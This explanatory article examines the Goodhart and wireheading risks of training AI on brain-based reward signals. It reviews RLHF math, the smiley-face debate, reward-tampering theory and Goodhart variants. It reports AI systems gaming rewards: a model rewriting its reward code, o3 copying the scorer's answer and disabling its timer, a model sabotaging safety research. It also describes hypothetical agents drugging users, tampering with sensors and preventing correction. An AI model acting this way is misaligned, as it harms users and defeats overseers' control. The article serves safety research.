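# Goodhart and wireheading risks of training AI on human neural reward signals

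## What does it mean to train an AI on human neural reward signals?

A neural reward signal is a measurement of brain activity, or of a bodily reaction such as heart rate or sweating, that researchers take to show how good or bad something is for a person. Training an AI system on such a signal means adjusting the system until its outputs tend to raise the reading. Some researchers propose supplementing the ratings people now give chatbot answers with these signals, hoping that a brain reaction shows more of what someone values than a click does. The main objection is that a system trained to raise a reading will learn to do whatever raises it, whether or not the person is better off.

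### Learning from ratings

The proposal builds on a method that chatbot developers already use. A chatbot that receives the message "I have a job interview tomorrow and I can't sleep" could answer in many ways, and at any point in its training it has some probability of giving each answer. The rule that assigns these probabilities is called the policy, and training changes it. To improve the policy, the developers need a reward, which is a number that is high for good answers and low for bad ones. Nobody can write down a formula for what makes an answer to this message good.

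So the developers ask people to compare answers. A rater sees two answers to the message, perhaps a list of nine relaxation techniques and a shorter reply that suggests one technique and adds some reassurance, and picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes any message and answer and returns a score predicting what raters would prefer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method later developers followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. RLHF is now one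 of several stages of training.

Raters never see most of what the chatbot writes during the reinforcement learning. The training relies instead on the reward model's estimates, which can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy trained on the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, and for this reason adds a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty to the training objective. The developers keep a frozen copy of the chatbot, called the reference model, usually as it stood before the reinforcement learning began. They then penalize the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the copy. Suppose the reference model would give a certain answer once in a thousand tries and the policy now gives it once in ten. The ratio is 100, its natural logarithm is about 4.6, and the penalty is 4.6 times a factor β that the developers choose. With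 β at 0.1, the penalty is almost half a point of reward. The larger β is, the closer the chatbot stays to its starting point and the less it can change to raise its score.

### Adding a brain recording

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes adding neural data to this procedure and calls the result reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB). Raters would still read and judge answers, but their brain activity would be recorded as they did so. Roboticists have used reward and error signals recorded from the scalp to guide learning machines since at least 2010. Donoso's proposal would apply the idea to the large models behind chatbots and use richer signals of value.

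What such a recording contains depends on the instrument:

- **Electroencephalography (EEG)** picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is fast, cheap and wearable, but imprecise about where the activity arises, and it mostly registers the cortex, the brain's outer layer.
- **Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI)** tracks changes in blood flow and oxygenation throughout the brain. It locates activity well and follows it slowly, and the person has to lie still inside a scanner.
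- **Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS)** uses light to follow similar blood changes from a wearable device, and reaches only the surface of the cortex.
- **Implanted electrodes** give sharp recordings from a small area. Surgeons lay some of them on the cortex and insert others into the tissue beneath, almost always for medical reasons.

Depth matters because part of the brain's reward system lies well below the surface. Donoso picks out three regions. Activity in the ventral striatum, deep under the cortex, tracks expected reward. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, appears to register the value of very different goods on a common scale. Studies associate the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex with the size of a reward and with how much someone would pay for something. Of the non-surgical methods above, only fMRI can measure activity in the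 ventral striatum. A headset cheap enough to put on every rater cannot, though Donoso hopes that software may eventually predict fMRI activity from EEG.

His paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. It does give one concrete objective for training, which in shortened notation reads:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \alpha B - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \,\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

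- *J* is the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible by adjusting the chatbot's parameters.
- 𝔼 takes the average over messages from a dataset and the answers that the policy gives to them. Everything inside the brackets refers to one such pair of message and answer.
- *r* is the reward model's score for the pair, exactly as in RLHF.
- *B* is the neural signal: a single number for the pair, which researchers would extract from activity in regions such as the three just described. The factor α sets its weight.
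- The last term is the KL penalty. π is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that the reference model gives to it, and β sets the size of the charge.

With α at zero, this is ordinary RLHF. As α grows, the neural signal can outweigh the raters' preferences. Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and another 1.6, while the neural signal gives them 0.2 and 1.0. Ignoring the penalty, the raters' favourite leads by 2.05 to 1.85 when α is 0.25, but the other answer leads by 2.6 to 2.2 when α is 1. The formula does not specify α.

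Researchers could obtain *B* by recording people as they read each answer. But reinforcement learning produces far more answers than anyone could read in a scanner, so Donoso allows for a predictor model trained on earlier recordings to estimate the neural response to answers no one has seen. The chatbot then trains against a model of a brain, much as it trains against a model of a rater in RLHF.

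Donoso intends the brain data to complement ratings rather than replace them, which is why *r* stays in the formula. He also has offline training in mind, in which developers would use the recordings before release and the finished chatbot would not read users' brain activity. This separates RLHB from a closed loop, in which a person's measured response to one output guides the next. The separation may not last, because later in the paper Donoso imagines neural interfaces that let a model adapt its answers to a user's attention, curiosity or stress during the conversation while supplying new training data.

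### Why proponents want such signals

A rating reduces a reaction to one choice and takes effort to give. Donoso argues that because brain data is continuous, it could sometimes allow smoother adjustment than discrete ratings. Some of the brain's valuation is also automatic, which in his view makes the data somewhat objective.

The signal's involuntary character is also a drawback. A rater who laughs at a cruel joke can still give it a low rating after reflection, but *B* doesn't include that later judgment. Only the weight that the developers leave on *r* preserves it.

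Proponents also hope to capture several dimensions of a reaction at once. A reader may approve of an answer and also find it funny, embarrassing and dull, and hardly anyone could report on a dozen such scales simultaneously. Donoso suggests that markers of confidence could give more weight to ratings the rater feels sure of, negative feelings could count as penalties, and signs of novelty could flag unusual outputs for closer review. Eye tracking could show which sentence the person was reading when the signal changed. Some of the relevant brain structures, such as the amygdala and the insula, are again hard to measure from the scalp, so skin conductance or facial expression might work better than a cheap headset.

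It is far from settled whether training on neural signals is better than asking people more questions. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) identify two situations where brain data would be worth collecting. One is when it carries more information per dollar than behaviour does, which they call a high bar. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, and one estimate puts the limit for a wide range of overt behaviour at 10. Among the brain interfaces they list, implanted electrodes reach about 13 bits per second for decoding speech, fMRI about 7 for decoding text, EEG 1.3 for free spelling and fNIRS less than 0.1. (EEG does much better when the person watches flickering targets, but that is little help here.) None of these rates is for decoding how much someone valued something. Donoso argues that adding EEG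 to a rating session should be only marginally more expensive, because the session takes place anyway.

The case for neural reward is stronger in the other situation, where behaviour cannot reveal what the researchers want to know. Mineault and colleagues mention moral judgement, complex emotions, reactions that people cannot explain, and hidden states such as motives that may not match a person's words.

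More ambitious versions of the idea came up in January 2023, when 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to list ways neurotechnology might help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. The *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, which its organisers called preliminary, describes six groups of approaches, one of which uses brain-computer interfaces to create a reward signal. One variant would measure well-being through interfaces worn by much of humanity and feed the results into training afterwards. The other would use human cognition as the live reward for a learning agent, which would test people's responses to actions it might take. Neither description includes Donoso's anchor to ratings.

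### The chain from welfare to reward

All of these schemes depend on a series of stand-ins:

**welfare → brain activity → recording → decoder → reward**

The decoder is the model that turns a recording into a score. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a working one. Ten people wore 64-electrode EEG caps while each judged 130 computer-generated images as satisfying or unsatisfying by pressing a button. The decoder took two seconds of signal, ending 0.3 seconds before the button press to keep hand movement out of the data, and returned a probability that the person was satisfied. The best version was right about 81 per cent of the time. When the system was in use, a score below 0.5 triggered a rewritten prompt and a new image. The experiment adjusted outputs on the spot and trained no image model, so it is not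 RLHB, but it includes every step from brain activity to score.

It also shows how much can be lost at each step. The decoder learned from button presses, so its standard of satisfaction was itself a rating. Zhang and colleagues discarded trials in which people changed their minds on a second look, so the 81 per cent applies only to judgements that stayed the same. EEG misses activity deep in the brain, and Donoso concedes that inferring a mental process from an active region is not straightforward. Brain activity is also only a partial guide to welfare, since being pleased with a picture for three seconds is little evidence of how a person's life is going. RLHB adds another gap because the brain recordings come from a paid rater, not the person the chatbot later serves.

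The target, at the left end of the chain, is what researchers want the signal to stand for, such as a person's welfare or considered preferences. The measured signal is a proxy, a quantity that training raises in place of the target. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. The law applies to ratings too, and Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective."

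A neural reward could diverge from the person's welfare at any step between the two. An answer might thrill the reader but be useless, which breaks the link between welfare and brain activity. Another might make the reader clench their jaw, and a decoder could mistake the muscle's electrical activity for approval. Both answers would be trigger outputs, meaning outputs that raise the measured signal without serving the person.

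Wireheading means obtaining a reward signal by acting on the signal or its source, without doing what the signal was meant to reward. The term comes from experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes two uses of it. In the first, the wireheading happens in a person, at the second link of the chain. For example, an AI with the goal of making people happy might drug them, which would produce the brain activity of a good life without giving them one. In the second, it happens in a machine, at the far end of the chain, when an AI gains access to its own reward and sets it to the maximum. This requires no change in anyone's brain, whereas a wireheaded person really does have the brain activity that the decoder reports.

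## What is the argument that the AI would trigger the signal directly?

A system rewarded for a sign of happiness would find other ways to produce that sign, according to an argument more than twenty years older than Donoso's proposal. The argument was first made against a plan to reward machines for smiles and other outward signs of happiness.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's smiling faces

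The debate began with *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a magazine column by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard argued against controlling intelligent machines with fixed laws, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give the machines values instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as a source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had been doing. Hibbard's recognizer does the same job as the decoder in RLHB, but takes its input from a camera and a microphone instead of an EEG cap.

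He did foresee that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn behaviour that killed unhappy people, so he suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the design would fail much worse. On a mailing list in 2003, he wrote that a drug he called "euphoride" or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy the recognizer. He thought the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions. Its model of the world would connect happiness with family, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with things like drug addiction. He compared this to a baby, whose simple responses to warmth and milk grow into a rich attachment to its mother.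 He said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple reward for him too, but it had never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Yudkowsky (2008) replaced the mannequins with smiley faces in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he asked whether Hibbard's machine would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of them. Hibbard (2006), who had seen a draft, accused Yudkowsky in *Reply to AIRisk* of contradicting himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

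In an email that June, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as a person would. Any computer can tell that two pictures differ, but whether both count as smiles depends on a rule that the pictures don't contain. Suppose the training examples are human smiles on one side and frowns, cats and boats on the other. The rules "a smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both classify every example correctly, so more intelligence would not be enough to choose between them.

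In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story he admitted may not be true. Army researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it classifies their held-back test photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

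By then Hibbard had changed the design. In his 2004 version, the machine would keep learning what human happiness looks like, and agreement from the people it recognized would reinforce that learning. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could then count as agreement. He also argued that a flawless smile recognizer would not help, because a machine with enough power could fix a real human face in a permanent smile, and the recognizer would correctly classify it as a smile.

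For brain signals, forced smiles and drug-induced euphoria matter more than the smiley faces. An AI that makes smiley faces exploits an error in the recognizer, and engineers might reduce such errors with better data. An AI that holds a person's face in a smile, or fills their brain with euphoriant drugs, exploits no error. The smile or euphoria is really there, but it is no longer connected to the person's welfare in the usual way.

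Hibbard eventually accepted a version of this argument. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the AI would maximize its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face claim, though he now called it moot. His concession applies to more than smiles, since by 2008 he was proposing that the machine learn to recognize "long-term life satisfaction". A broader measure of happiness therefore does not remove the incentive to change the person being measured.

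### Bostrom's examples

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem "perverse instantiation", which means that an AI satisfies its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. In one example, retold in Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*, an AI whose goal is to make a person smile paralyses the person's facial muscles into a constant smile.

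If the programmers then forbid direct interference with the muscles, the AI could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them, according to a discussion of the book on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). If the programmers give up on smiles and ask for happiness, it could implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and keep people in a permanent "bliss loop".

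Of these examples, the electrodes are the closest to neural reward. Changing the goal from smiles to happiness was meant to better capture what the programmers cared about, but it moved the AI's intervention closer to the brain's reward system.

Bostrom also answers Hibbard's charge of contradiction. The AI may understand that the programmers did not mean this, but that understanding does not change its final goal, which is the one they wrote down.

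### Rewards from the body

Hibbard and Bostrom were writing about imagined machines, but Silver and Sutton (2025), two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, made a related proposal for the near future. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human ratings limit what AI can learn, because raters judge an action before seeing its consequences, and so an agent cannot discover a strategy better than its raters can appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from an action's effects on the world.

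Some of these rewards would come from people's bodies. A health assistant could draw its reward from the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity. Users could also report how a cake tasted or how bad a headache was. The long list of candidate signals includes pleasure and pain, along with profit, exam results and likes.

Silver and Sutton recognize that a single fixed signal would make a poor goal, and propose a safeguard with two levels. In its simplest form the reward is a weighted sum:

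$$R_w = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Here each *s* is a measurement, such as hours of sleep, and each *w* is its weight. At the lower level, the agent acts to maximize *R*. At the upper level, a second process adjusts the weights to improve the user's feedback, such as reported satisfaction. If an assistant keeps its user in bed for twelve hours to raise the sleep score, the user complains and the second process lowers the weight on sleep. Silver and Sutton say this could correct a bad reward before it did serious damage, though with no guarantee of perfect alignment. They also concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

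Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, replied within weeks in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). He lists ways the AI could earn the fitness reward without improving anyone's fitness. It could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. Silver had suggested in a podcast that a system could respond to people's distress and happiness signals. Byrnes answers that the AI could then force people to give off more happiness signals, or modify them so that they do.

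He objects that the second level chooses among bad options. If every way of weighting, say, a hundred measurements rewards some form of cheating or coercion, a clever method for choosing the weights does not help. And if the user's feedback is itself the final reward, the AI can force the user to give good feedback.

The timing is less clear. Byrnes argues that every combination is dangerous, but most of his examples require an agent that can overpower its user. He accepts that for now developers can watch what a system does, switch it off, change the reward and try again, though he expects this to fail once an AI can anticipate the correction and plan around it. Silver and Sutton's safeguard depends on the complaint arriving in time, and an AI that could prevent complaints would have a reason to do so.

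However, some failures don't require such an agent. An assistant that only gives advice could recommend beta blockers, which lower resting heart rate without exercise.

### The argument in four premises

These examples share a structure:

1. The signal is a proxy, so it can rise while the target does not.
2. Some outputs raise the signal without serving the person.
3. Training or planning can find these outputs.
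4. Nothing else in the objective rules them out.

It follows that a system optimized for the signal will produce trigger outputs.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, since a brain recording is a different thing from a person's welfare, but how far the two diverge is an empirical question. Premises 2 and 3 are entirely empirical. Premise 2 depends on whether some images, words or interventions excite the measured response in people without doing them any good. Premise 3 depends on whether training algorithms would find outputs that do this, since a trigger output that no training run finds does no harm.

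Premise 4 is partly a matter of reading the objective. Hibbard's 2001 machine has little besides happiness to aim at, while Donoso's formula includes the raters' score and the KL penalty. But a competing term has to be strong enough, and that is empirical too. If training finds the best possible policy for Donoso's formula, the relative frequency of a trigger output *t* and a helpful answer *h* to the same message is:

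$$\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi(h)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)} \times \exp\left(\frac{(r_t - r_h) + \alpha\,(B_t - B_h)}{\beta}\right)$$

The first fraction on the right is how often the reference model gives *t* relative to *h*. Training multiplies this ratio by a factor that depends on how much *t* loses in ratings and gains in neural signal. Suppose *t* scores 0.4 lower than *h* with the raters and 0.8 higher on the neural signal, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives *t* once for every hundred times it gives *h*. If α is 0.25, training lowers the ratio to about one trigger output for every 740 helpful answers. If α is 1, training raises the ratio more than fiftyfold, to about one trigger output for every two helpful answers.

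The argument is therefore weaker against Donoso's proposal than against Hibbard's, but it still applies.

### The training route and the planning route

Premise 3 covers two very different processes, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together.

On the training route, the system can come to trigger the signal without aiming to. Suppose a chatbot writes several answers to the same message during training, and one ends on a cliffhanger. The model that predicts brain responses gives this answer a high score, so the learning algorithm makes it and similar answers more likely. After many rounds, the chatbot ends most of its answers with a cliffhanger. The chatbot needs no information about brains or brain recording for this to happen. It only has to produce the trigger output sometimes, and that output has to score higher than the others.

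On the planning route, the system predicts the consequences of its possible actions and chooses one because it expects a high reward. It could drug the person, move a sensor electrode, or change the decoder's code. Because it need not have tried any of these before, the planning route is more dangerous than the training route, but it also requires more of the system. The system needs an accurate model of where its reward comes from, a way to interfere, and an aim that the interference would serve.

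Byrnes's paint shaker and Bostrom's electrodes are examples of the planning route. A chatbot trained offline on predicted brain responses, as Donoso proposes, is mainly at risk from the training route, because it can only write text during training.

### Why a planner would tamper with its reward

The theory of the planning route starts from idealized agents. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which kinds of agent would use a "delusion box", an imagined device that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent rewrite its own observations. An agent that maximizes reward would use it, because its reward is part of what it observes and the box can set that reward to the maximum. So would an agent that seeks a goal it can only check through its observations, and one that tries to predict its observations, since a constant input is easy to predict.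 Only an agent that seeks knowledge of the world would have no use for the box, because it would cut the agent off from anything new.

An agent that uses the delusion box wireheads itself without interfering with people. An agent rewarded through a headset and decoder could do something similar by replacing the headset's output with a recording of a delighted person's brain activity. It would then no longer need a person's brain to produce the signal.

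Later work asked how designers might remove the incentive. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, sorted the sources of misalignment in such agents and described ways to remove each one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues then analysed the problem with causal diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their diagrams use arrows to show what the agent's actions can influence. An agent has a reason to tamper with something when a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is trying to maximize. They distinguish three kinds of tampering:

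- The agent may change the reward function, which in the case of neural reward means altering the decoder.
- It may corrupt the input to that function, for instance by interfering with the recording.
- If people's feedback trains the reward function, it may manipulate the feedback.

One remedy for the first kind is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. Suppose an agent collects diamonds and could flip a switch that made rocks count as well. Its current reward function assigns no value to a future full of rocks, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

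This would discourage an agent from rewriting the decoder, but it would not protect the person. The current decoder gives a high score to intense reward activity in the brain, whatever caused it, so an agent trying to maximize that decoder's score would still have a reason to drug someone. Designers would need a reward function that distinguished good causes of the activity from bad ones to remove that reason, and they turned to brain signals partly because they had no such function.

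*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a thought experiment in which a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that its reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on whatever number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

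The experiment is cheap compared with what it might reveal. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step honestly, could earn 1 by tampering, and has 10,000 steps left. If it gives the camera hypothesis a 10 per cent chance, the test has an expected gain of about 400 and costs it at most a step's reward. Once the paper works, the agent has a reason to keep people from ever taking it away, and Cohen and colleagues argue that this could end in catastrophe. Their conclusion depends on six assumptions, in outline:

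- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers hoped for.
- The experiment costs little.
- An agent with enough actions available can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at a game it is possible to win.

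A chatbot that stops learning before release and can only write text is far from meeting the fifth assumption. An agent with internet access and a live feed from its user's headset comes closer. The argument also assumes that the agent is trying to maximize its future reward.

### Does a trained system pursue reward?

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner denies that reinforcement learning normally produces such an agent. He points out that the learning algorithm uses reward to change a network by strengthening whatever computations led to the reward, and that nothing in this process requires the network to represent reward or have it as a goal.

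He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and carrying it to the bin. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no reason to seize the button, because training has only strengthened its thoughts about rubbish. Hibbard relied on a similar intuition in 2003 when he said that his wife's happy voice had never tempted him to replace her with a tape recording.

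Turner's objection hardly applies to the training route. If a chatbot writes a cliffhanger and gets a high neural score, training strengthens the habit of writing cliffhangers, just as his account predicts. But the objection does add a limit, because reward can only strengthen what the system has done or something closely related. A chatbot that has never tampered with a sensor does not acquire the habit merely because tampering would have raised its score.

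The objection is stronger against the planning route, because it undermines the inference from "training selected this system for reward" to "this system is trying to get reward". There are three main replies to it.

The simplest argument that an AI would trigger the signal directly is that some systems are designed to pursue reward. Turner restricts his counterargument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without planning ahead. It doesn't cover an agent like Ring and Orseau's, which predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest.

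Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover* (2022) that training on many varied tasks would favour the aim of getting high ratings, if the system were capable enough to form that aim. Human raters make mistakes, and wherever they do, a system that aims for high ratings scores better than one that aims to be honest. The same reasoning would apply if a neural decoder with predictable errors replaced the raters.

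Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton suggests a third answer, although he does not direct it at Turner. He describes agents that judge plans with a learned estimate of value, which resembles the reward in familiar situations but can diverge from it in new ones. He argues that people work like this too. Many avoid an addictive drug although it would be intensely rewarding, and some alcoholics take medication that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect changing their own reward to match what they value. An AI that did the same would not be wireheading, but its designers would lose control of what it was trying to do. The absence of reward-seeking is therefore no evidence that a system has the goals its reward was meant to teach.

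Experiments have begun to show what trained models do when they have access to the scoring mechanism. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattery. When they then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward, it rewrote the code in only 45 of 32,768 attempts, but a model without the earlier training never did. No one had trained the model to rewrite its reward code, so Turner's limit is not absolute.

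More recent models exploit the scorer much more often. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see the scoring code. On a larger set of other tasks, the figure was below 1 per cent. In one case, where o3 was supposed to write a faster program, it searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated, returned that, and disabled the mechanism that timed it. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted such behaviour, its answer was no every time, which is roughly what Bostrom's account would suggest.

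Neither result proves that the models want reward. METR was testing a finished model, so there was no training reward to collect, and o3 may have learned to make tests pass by any available means. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) provides some support for Turner's picture. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks that it already knew how to cheat on, and it went on to misbehave in unrelated ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so what the model learned depended on more than the reward.

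For neural reward, the difference between an AI that wants reward itself and one with a general habit of tampering with whatever scores it may matter less than it first appears. The habit alone would be dangerous if the AI could reach the headset, the decoder or the person wearing the headset.

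## Why does strong optimization separate a signal from what it stands for?

A neural signal can be a good guide to which of two answers served a person better and still be a poor target to maximize. Comparing two ordinary answers keeps the signal within the range where researchers checked it, but a system that maximizes the signal searches thousands of answers for the highest reading, which may fall outside that range. An unusually high reading may mean that the answer is very good or that the measurement has a large error. The harm depends on the pattern of errors and how hard the system searches.

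### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart made his observation in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a chatbot writes ten answers and the developers keep the one with the strongest neural reading. Its lead comes partly from quality and partly from chance, such as the rater happening to remember something pleasant. On average, the chosen answer is therefore worse than one would expect from its reading. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this, but it is the easiest failure to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that someone who knows how noisy a measure is can use Bayes' rule to discount its readings.

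Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leaves the range where the measure worked. A decoder might learn from people's reactions to ordinary answers, where stronger reward activity goes with greater satisfaction. Training the AI then favours answers that provoke stronger reactions than any the decoder learned from. The decoder may have fitted a straight line to a relationship that curves further out, or the relationship itself may change. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that misreads wind speeds above its design limit. In the brain, reward activity might track satisfaction at moderate levels but craving at very high ones.

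Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. An answer that solves a person's problem makes them feel better, which raises their reward activity and then the reading. Changing a later step in this chain doesn't change the earlier ones. A drug that raises reward activity wireheads the person and leaves the problem unsolved. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as an "intermediary intervention". Feeding the decoder a fake recording wireheads the machine, and would be "metric manipulation", which they compare to a teacher changing the grades. A chatbot can also intervene in a small way with text alone, by adding a good joke to useless advice.

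Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. If publishers knew that a chatbot was learning from predicted brain responses, they could fill their articles with phrases that score well to get the chatbot to quote them. An AI that had come to aim for reward would also be an adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the money.

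More recordings would reduce the noise, and recordings of more unusual outputs would extend the decoder's range. Neither would help much against interference or an adversary.

### Choosing from ten outputs or ten thousand

A small example shows how the first of these failures can be harmless and the next one serious. Each output has a true value *U*, which is how well it serves the person, and an error *E*. *U* and *E* are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The signal is *M* = *U* + *E*. The developers generate *n* outputs and keep the one with the highest signal, which is called best-of-*n* sampling.

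With ten outputs, the winner has a mean signal of about 2.18 and a mean true value of about 1.09. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. For independent normal variables with a mean of zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid M = m] = m \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Here the value and the error have equal variance, so half of the gain in the signal is real. If the error had three times the variance of the value, only a quarter of the gain would be real. The person still benefits in both cases, and a longer search benefits them more. The output with the highest signal among 10,000 has a mean true value of about 2.72.

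Now suppose that one output in a thousand is a trigger, with a signal of 8 and a true value of −2. A signal of 8 is more than five standard deviations above average, so a trigger beats practically every ordinary output. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact size:

| Outputs to choose from | Chance that a trigger is among them | Winner's mean signal | Winner's mean true value | KL divergence, at most (nats) |
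|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.23 | 1.06 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.97 | 1.41 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.74 | −0.42 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 8.00 | −2.00 | 8.21 |

The signal rises in every row. The true value improves between 10 and 100 outputs, then collapses.

A test on ordinary outputs would barely reveal the problem, because the triggers only lower the correlation between signal and value from 0.71 to 0.68. A researcher who checked the signal on 500 outputs would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no triggers.

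The last column shows how far the selection moves the outputs from the reference model. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm in the KL penalty, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that for best-of-*n* it is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Searching a thousand times as many outputs raises this bound only from 1.40 to 8.21 nats. The actual divergence in the bottom row is lower, at about 6.9 nats, because the selection turns an output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 into a near certainty, and log 1,000 is 6.9.

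Optimizing a flawed signal can reduce the true reward from the start, without improving it first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes exact results for a similar model, starting from a true reward of 0.31. When the signal scores bad but rare outputs too highly, selection first raises the true reward to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. When the signal scores an already common output too highly, the true reward falls from the start. If a chatbot already flatters its users often and the decoder scores flattery too highly, there may be no early improvement.

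### The best policy under the RLHB objective

Best-of-*n* only selects among finished outputs, whereas RLHB would change the policy itself. It is possible to work out exactly which policy maximizes Donoso's objective. Take a single message, and write *s*(*y*) = *r*(*y*) + α*B*(*y*) for the total reward of an answer *y*. The objective is then:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[s(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

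Consider the policy that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y) + \alpha B(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *s*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) + β log *Z*. If we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

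$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

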